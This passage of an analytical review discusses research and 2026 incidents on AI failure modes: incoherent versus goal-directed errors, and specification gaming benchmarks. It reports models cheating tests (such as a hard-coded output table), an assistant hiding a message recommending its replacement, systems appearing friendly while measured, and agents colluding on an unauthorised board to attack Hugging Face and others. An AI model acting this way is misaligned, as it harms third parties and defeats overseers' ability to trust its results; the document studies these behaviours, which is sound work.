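A commenter who defended the research gave a better reason to think it relevant. Some people expect AI systems to become very good at achieving goals in general before training has given them the right goal. Such a system could usually identify the action that best served its goal, so its actions would probably vary little between attempts. If capable systems' errors are mostly erratic, that is some evidence that AI is not developing this way. The commenter called the present evidence extremely weak.

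It is weaker still for systems that deceive. RobertM complained that the paper basically assumes away systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, because such a system would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted, which the measure counts as bias. This is true once the system acts on its goal, but RobertM pointed out that it could look friendly, with only erratic errors, for as long as anyone was measuring it.

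### Size, length and what explains them

The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. RobertM considered this selective, since in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five question groups and rose slightly in the hardest.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments. By his count, error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings, and the third was mixed. The two clear results come from the survey of opinions and the small transformers, while the mixed one comes from the only test of real language models. RobertM's reading is therefore the better summary for forecasting language models. Both readings are compatible with Sohl-Dickstein's more careful claim that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make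 errors on a fixed task more coherent.

RobertM did not dispute the finding about length, but others criticised it. One commenter thought it obvious, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and there is no reason to expect deliberate misbehaviour to increase as well. Splitting attempts at the same question into a longer and a shorter half partly addresses this objection, because accuracy was about the same in both.

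Another critic accepted the correlation but attributed it to the questions rather than the models. A short argument may make only one answer to a question plausible, while a long argument could make several plausible. For example, a quick estimate might support only option B, while a long calculation with several approximations could end at B, C or D. Longer attempts would then disagree more, whoever made them. If so, long attempts would still vary predictably more, but the variation would reveal little about how models work inside. The experiments don't rule out this explanation.

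Hägele and colleagues offered a theoretical reason to expect the pattern but didn't test what causes it. They described a language model as a dynamical system, something whose state changes step by step according to a rule, and pointed out that hardly any such systems optimise a fixed goal. RobertM replied in a post that hardly any of them produce grammatical English either, and that training doesn't pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, because developers have to work hard for every useful property. But then the argument gives no reason to think that training a model to optimise reliably is harder than training it to have the right goal.

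RobertM also noted that companies are already working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this work reduces the total number of errors but doesn't target the split between bias and variance. A model could therefore finish longer tasks while its remaining failures became more erratic.

### What the researchers changed

One of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion. They wrote that a more exact name would be "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning whether separate attempts go wrong in the same way. The experiments didn't study how few errors a model makes, or whether its errors within one attempt are related. The same researcher agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post that accompanied the paper,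 which he said had been put together much more hastily than the paper, but he still thought RobertM was wrong about the paper.

The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised paper makes this claim about their failures instead, and uses the term "error-incoherence". The blog post changed more. RobertM quotes the first version as saying that larger scale "doesn't imply supercoherence", which means pursuing a goal far more single-mindedly than any human does. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues claim only that larger scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. They also call the finding about long tasks their most robust, and warn that their method can reveal little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives, because it needs a known right answer.

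The revised abstract keeps the main forecast that AI will cause occasional industrial accidents and be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The experiments support the claim about erratic failures on long tasks much better than the claim about goals.

A later LessWrong post, *from drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon*, uses the narrower name for unreliability in systems that work through long chains of steps with tools. It makes no claim about deception or agency. The evidence fits this more modest use of the idea well.

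### When the objective itself is wrong

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between what a model does and what its training rewards, and another between what training rewards and what people want. They believe the second gap was not meaningful in their tasks, since a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. But they qualify their forecast because they worry that this gap will come to dominate the error where the training objective is badly specified. More capable models should get closer to what training rewards, so their variance and the rest of their bias would shrink, but the mistake in the objective would remain.

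Suppose a model's error consists of 50 units of variance, 40 of bias from imperfect training and 10 of bias from a flawed reward. Its error-incoherence is 50%. If a stronger model has 5 units of variance and 4 of training bias but the same 10 from the reward, the total falls from 100 to 19 and error-incoherence falls to 26%. More than half of the remaining error comes from the flawed reward.

Such failures can be very consistent. Two of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained ended up cheating almost every time, which would give them a very low error-incoherence. The hot mess results therefore don't conflict with experiments in which stronger optimisation of a flawed proxy did steady harm. For this reason, the revised post recommends putting relatively more effort into preventing reward hacking.

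### Forecasting a stronger model's errors

The result on task length is the most useful for prediction. Developers who give a model longer tasks should expect its failures to vary more between attempts, at least where the training objective matches what they want. Running a task several times and comparing the results should then catch many of the errors. Developers would learn little about the next failure from a single one, and they would usually forecast better from the model's failure rate than from a supposed hidden goal.

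Extending the trend to tasks much longer than those tested is risky. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance tends to accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects it, but a small consistent error accumulates faster. For example, a robot meant to walk in a straight line might stray about 1 cm left or right at random with each step, and also always drift 0.1 cm to the left. After one step, the drift accounts for only 1% of the squared error. After 100 steps, the random errors typically add up to 10 cm, because many of them cancel out, and the drift also adds up to 10 cm. After 10,000 steps, the random errors add up to about 1 metre and the drift to 10 metres, so the drift accounts for 99% of the squared error.

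A real system may correct its drift, or its random errors may compound and grow faster than in this example. But a model whose failures look almost entirely erratic in hour-long tests could still have a slight drift that matters in work lasting months. Averaging many attempts would not remove the drift, but it would make it easier to see. In the average of 100 one-step walks, the leftward drift is already about as large as the typical random deviation.

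## Comparisons between weaker and stronger models in use

Most training experiments change one thing at a time, such as a network's size, but people who use AI choose between finished models that differ in many ways. They need to know whether a stronger model is more likely to exploit a flawed task. Recent studies that gave several models the same flawed tasks had mixed results. Stronger models did better on large programming projects, but they generally cheated more on tasks that nobody can complete honestly.

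### Programs that pass only the tests they can see

Developers now hand whole projects to coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. An agent can produce more code than anyone has time to read, so developers rely on automated tests, which become a proxy for the program they want. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading that proxy can be by giving agents 30 projects, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating system's core (about 110,000 lines).

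Each project has a written description and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, and each of them checks one feature. It never sees the hidden tests, which use several features together, as the description says real users will. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test joins two tables and groups the result. The researchers then calculate:

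gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The reference solutions pass both sets, so an honest program can have a gap of zero.

The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent called OpenCode running several other models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. They ranked the models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects. Almost all the models passed almost all the visible tests. Those with higher MMLU scores passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps, but no model's average gap was zero. Even some strong models had large gaps, such as Claude Code's, which was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its search for a solution.

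MMLU is a poor measure of strength here because it tests knowledge with short questions, while the projects require planning over thousands of lines of code. Zhao and colleagues call it a coarse proxy. When they sorted the finished programs by type of failure, they grouped the models by SWE-bench score instead, and the weaker group again produced fewer sound programs. This agreement supports the trend, but they tested fewer than ten models, from several companies, so some other difference between the models could explain it.

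Programming skill also affects the gap, so the gap doesn't measure cheating alone. If two models each pass 98% of the visible tests, and one passes 50% of the hidden tests and the other 80%, their gaps are 48 and 18 points. The second model wrote a better program, but it may be no less inclined to cheat. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, features worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't recognise columns from a joined table. This counts as an exploit, but no part of the program targeted the tests, and a more skilled programmer would probably have avoided the fault.

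Some solutions were clear cheats. One project was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Codex wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the model kept the candidate that passed the most visible tests, so it discarded the genuine compiler.

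Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and they often made the worst cases worse. The effect is clearer in an earlier study by the same team, printed with *SpecBench*, which asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics chips. The agents saw how fast each piece ran alone, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up a full training job. The share of tasks with an apparent improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100. A more able model narrowed the gap in the main study, but more search with the same models widened it here, so greater strength can predict either a smaller or a larger gap, depending on whether it comes from the model or the search.

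### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed the ambiguity about what counts as cheating by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. For example, the description might imply that a function returns 4 when given 2, while the test passes only if it returns 5. They changed a single expected answer in one version and added a contradictory test beside the correct one in another. They instructed the models to follow the description, and to stop and report any faulty test, so a model that passes has broken its instructions.

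The researchers made 349 such tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, and tested eight models. GPT-5, the most capable, cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. OpenAI's o3 cheated on 49% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

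Cheating successfully also takes skill. A model that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest, so this measure can make weak models look more honest than they are. The models cheated more often on altered tasks whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need time to understand a complicated program even when looking only for a shortcut.

Small changes to the instructions greatly changed how often the models cheated. On the LiveCodeBench puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser instruction but only 1% of the time under the strictest one. The strictest instruction reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, letting models hand a faulty task to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Comparing GPT-5 and o3 under different instructions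 could therefore make either model look worse.

### Settings where honest work scores less

Programming tests cover only some of the ways to exploit a task. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, used eight settings, five of them outside programming. In most of these settings, a model can behave honestly but may get a lower score for it:

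- A customer service agent should send every customer a link for rating it, but can leave the link out when the customer is rude.
- A sales agent that is short of its quota can record an invalid sale.
- An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it.
- In one multiple-choice setting, the model learns that a particular wrong answer will score highest. In another, a harmful action earns more than a harmless one.
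- In a data-entry task, the model can invent a summary of a missing article.
- In two sets of programming puzzles, one easy and one hard, a test demands a wrong answer.

Every leading model exploited the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate of exploitation, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. But Sonnet 3.7 did worse than later Claude models on *ImpossibleBench*, so a low rate in one collection of tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

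The researchers then compared four pairs of open models. In three pairs, the second model was made by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. In the fourth, the first model had already learned to imitate other models' reasoning. The second model in every pair exploited more, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A model that had exploited 10% of its opportunities would now exploit between 13% and 27%. The rates roughly quadrupled in the programming settings and rose by an average of 43% in the others.

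This is better evidence than a comparison between companies, because the models in each pair share most of their history. But it doesn't show whether the extra training made models more able to exploit the settings or more inclined to. Before that training, some models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything. The training also included programming problems, which may have rewarded cheating directly, as happened in the small-scale experiments by Khalifa and colleagues. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the leading models' training, so they couldn't tell how much of the exploitation came from such rewards and how much from the style of reasoning that training encourages.

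Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models whose reasoning effort the researchers could adjust exploited more at high effort than at low effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced exploitation. Instructions not to use a particular exploit reduced its use in every model except Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In real use, though, developers often don't know about an exploit in time to forbid it.

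### One explanation of the conflict

The results might be consistent if stronger models exploit less when they can do a task honestly and more when they can't. Suppose a weak model can do 40% of an ordinary set of tasks honestly and exploits 20% of the rest, which is 12% of all the tasks. A strong model that can do 90% honestly and exploits 60% of the rest exploits only 6% of all the tasks. On impossible tasks, the weak model exploits 20% and the strong model 60%. The strong model therefore exploits half as often as the weak one in a study of ordinary tasks and three times as often in a study of impossible ones, although each model exploits the same share of the tasks it can't do honestly in both studies.

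The explanation also predicts that the strong model's advantage will disappear on harder work. If the weak model could do only 10% of a harder set of tasks honestly and the strong model 50%, the weak model would exploit 18% of the tasks and the strong model 30%.

| Comparison | Can honest work get full marks? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More able models on large programming projects | Yes | Smaller gap, largely because their programs were better |
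| More able models on programming tasks with altered tests | No | More cheating in general, but less in newer Claude models than in Sonnet 3.7 |
| Models before and after reasoning training, in eight settings | Usually not | More exploitation after training |

The first two rows seem to support the explanation, but *SpecBench* supports it only weakly, because its gap mostly reflects the quality of the programs. Better evidence comes from letting models hand back a faulty task. GPT-5 cheated far less when it was allowed to do this, so many of its cheats probably depended on having no honest way to finish.

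Other results count against this explanation. The newer Claude models are more capable than Sonnet 3.7, yet they cheated less on impossible tasks. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench puzzles with one changed answer, although those are just as impossible as the SWE-bench tasks. Leading models also often exploited the multiple-choice setting with a revealed score, even though a model that knows the right answer there can simply give it.

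Models may exploit less when honest work would score as well as an exploit. That would fit the higher exploit rates after reasoning training in settings where honest work scores lower. It doesn't explain the Claude models' results or GPT-5's low exploit rate on the puzzles, so training and instructions must also matter.

The claim that ability reduces exploitation on doable tasks is still the least tested part of the explanation. A direct test would give each model an ordinary and an impossible version of tasks it has already solved honestly, then count the cheats in both. Zhong and colleagues came close when they used Claude models to look for cheating in successful attempts at the unaltered tasks. They checked some of the flagged attempts by hand, and most were real cheats, so models sometimes cheat even when an honest solution exists. But they were testing the Claude models as monitors,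 and their results don't show whether stronger models cheat less often on such tasks.

### Unrequested attacks

Tests of hacking skill have produced more serious behaviour than faked test results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations by July 2026. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unrequested attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people's programs depend on.

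OpenAI, however, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports figures from OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 serious flags (about 6 per 10,000 tasks) and Sol received 73 (about 13 per 10,000). But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

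Both results can be right, since Astra may behave better in most work and worse in a hacking exercise. This would fit the proposed explanation if the hacking exercise was much harder to complete by permitted means, but the overall frequencies don't separate tasks the models could do honestly from tasks they couldn't. They do show that a single ranking of OpenAI's models would mislead anyone using it for both kinds of work.

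In an earlier incident, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. The count overstates how often Mythos 5 did this, because seven of the actions came from a single run (Schneier on Security, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, 2026).

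The same article reports that a mistake in the instructions sometimes made the harder version of the challenge seem unsolvable. This again fits the idea that models look for forbidden routes when they can't find a permitted one. According to IT Brief UK, AISI's own explanation is that the agent kept pursuing its assigned objective. But most of the harmful actions came from just one of the several models that took the challenge, so the task's apparent impossibility is at most part of the cause.

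### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during another test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned from a total of six days at OpenAI. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

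SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of the activity on the board concerned challenges that the agents considered impossible and were trying to pass by tricking the automatic scorer. The attack grew out of these attempts, and the investigators concluded that its main purpose was probably to find out how the scorer worked.

As with Sol's cheating in METR's tests, it was easy to predict from the agents' goal that they would take an interest in the scorer, but not that they would attack another company. The case is also strong evidence that a system can cause serious harm while pursuing a goal as narrow as a test score, without a lasting ambition to gain power. The investigators' account gives no sign that the agents had such an ambition.

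The incident is weaker evidence that stronger models are more prone to such attacks. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, but comparing Sol with the other agents would require knowing how many copies of each model were running and which challenges they had. The investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all its data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so the habit may have begun well before the period the investigators examined.

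### Differences other than strength

Strong and weak models usually differ in their training. Companies choose different tasks, rewards and examples of good behaviour, and a newer model may have had more training both in programming and against cheating. This could explain why Claude models became more capable and cheated less on impossible tasks, while OpenAI's models improved less.

Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. In a statement quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI said that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses. In OpenAI's simulation, Sol received only about twice as many serious flags as Astra. The hundredfold figure is the company's claim about a possible reduction, so it doesn't measure the risk to ordinary users. But if it is roughly right, we can't learn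 much about a model from a comparison in which the safeguards also differ.

Access limits what any model can do. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating by the same models fell almost to zero. AISI's agents could reach real people only because they had internet access. Companies tend to give stronger models more tools and longer tasks because those models can use them better, so incident records will probably overstate the effect of strength alone.

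The number of copies also matters, and a test of a single agent would not measure its effect. OpenAI's 1,200 agents had many more chances than one agent to find a rare exploit, and they could use their message board to spread one agent's idea to hundreds of others.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge such studies. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that might help AI systems escape human control, including reward hacking and deception. Three reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the intended property (construct validity), whether it covered the whole of that property (content validity), and whether its results would hold outside the test (external validity).

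No study received the top rating for external validity. Based on two studies, the review judged reward hacking "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence supports the risk but has important weaknesses, not that the risk is improbable. In one of the studies, by Denison and colleagues (2024), models that had learned to exploit simple tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions, but in fewer than 1% of attempts and after artificial training designed to encourage exploitation.

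The reviewers searched for studies only until August 2025, so they did not assess the three newer sets of tests or the incidents of 2026, but their questions still apply. *ImpossibleBench* has the best construct validity of the three, because a model can hardly pass without breaking an instruction. However, it covers only programming, and its deliberately contradictory tests may differ from the faults developers leave by accident. *SpecBench* is closer to real projects but does not separate cheating from poor workmanship. The eight settings cover more kinds of exploitation, but some are artificial. A few models wrote that they might be in a test, and others may have noticed without writing it down.

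The incidents were attacks on real organisations, so this evidence doesn't depend on whether a simulation is realistic. But they are a weaker basis for comparing models, because nobody assigned models to them at random or held the safeguards constant. The attacks also happened while people were testing the models, often with safeguards off, so their frequency is a poor guide to how often the same models would attack anyone in everyday use.
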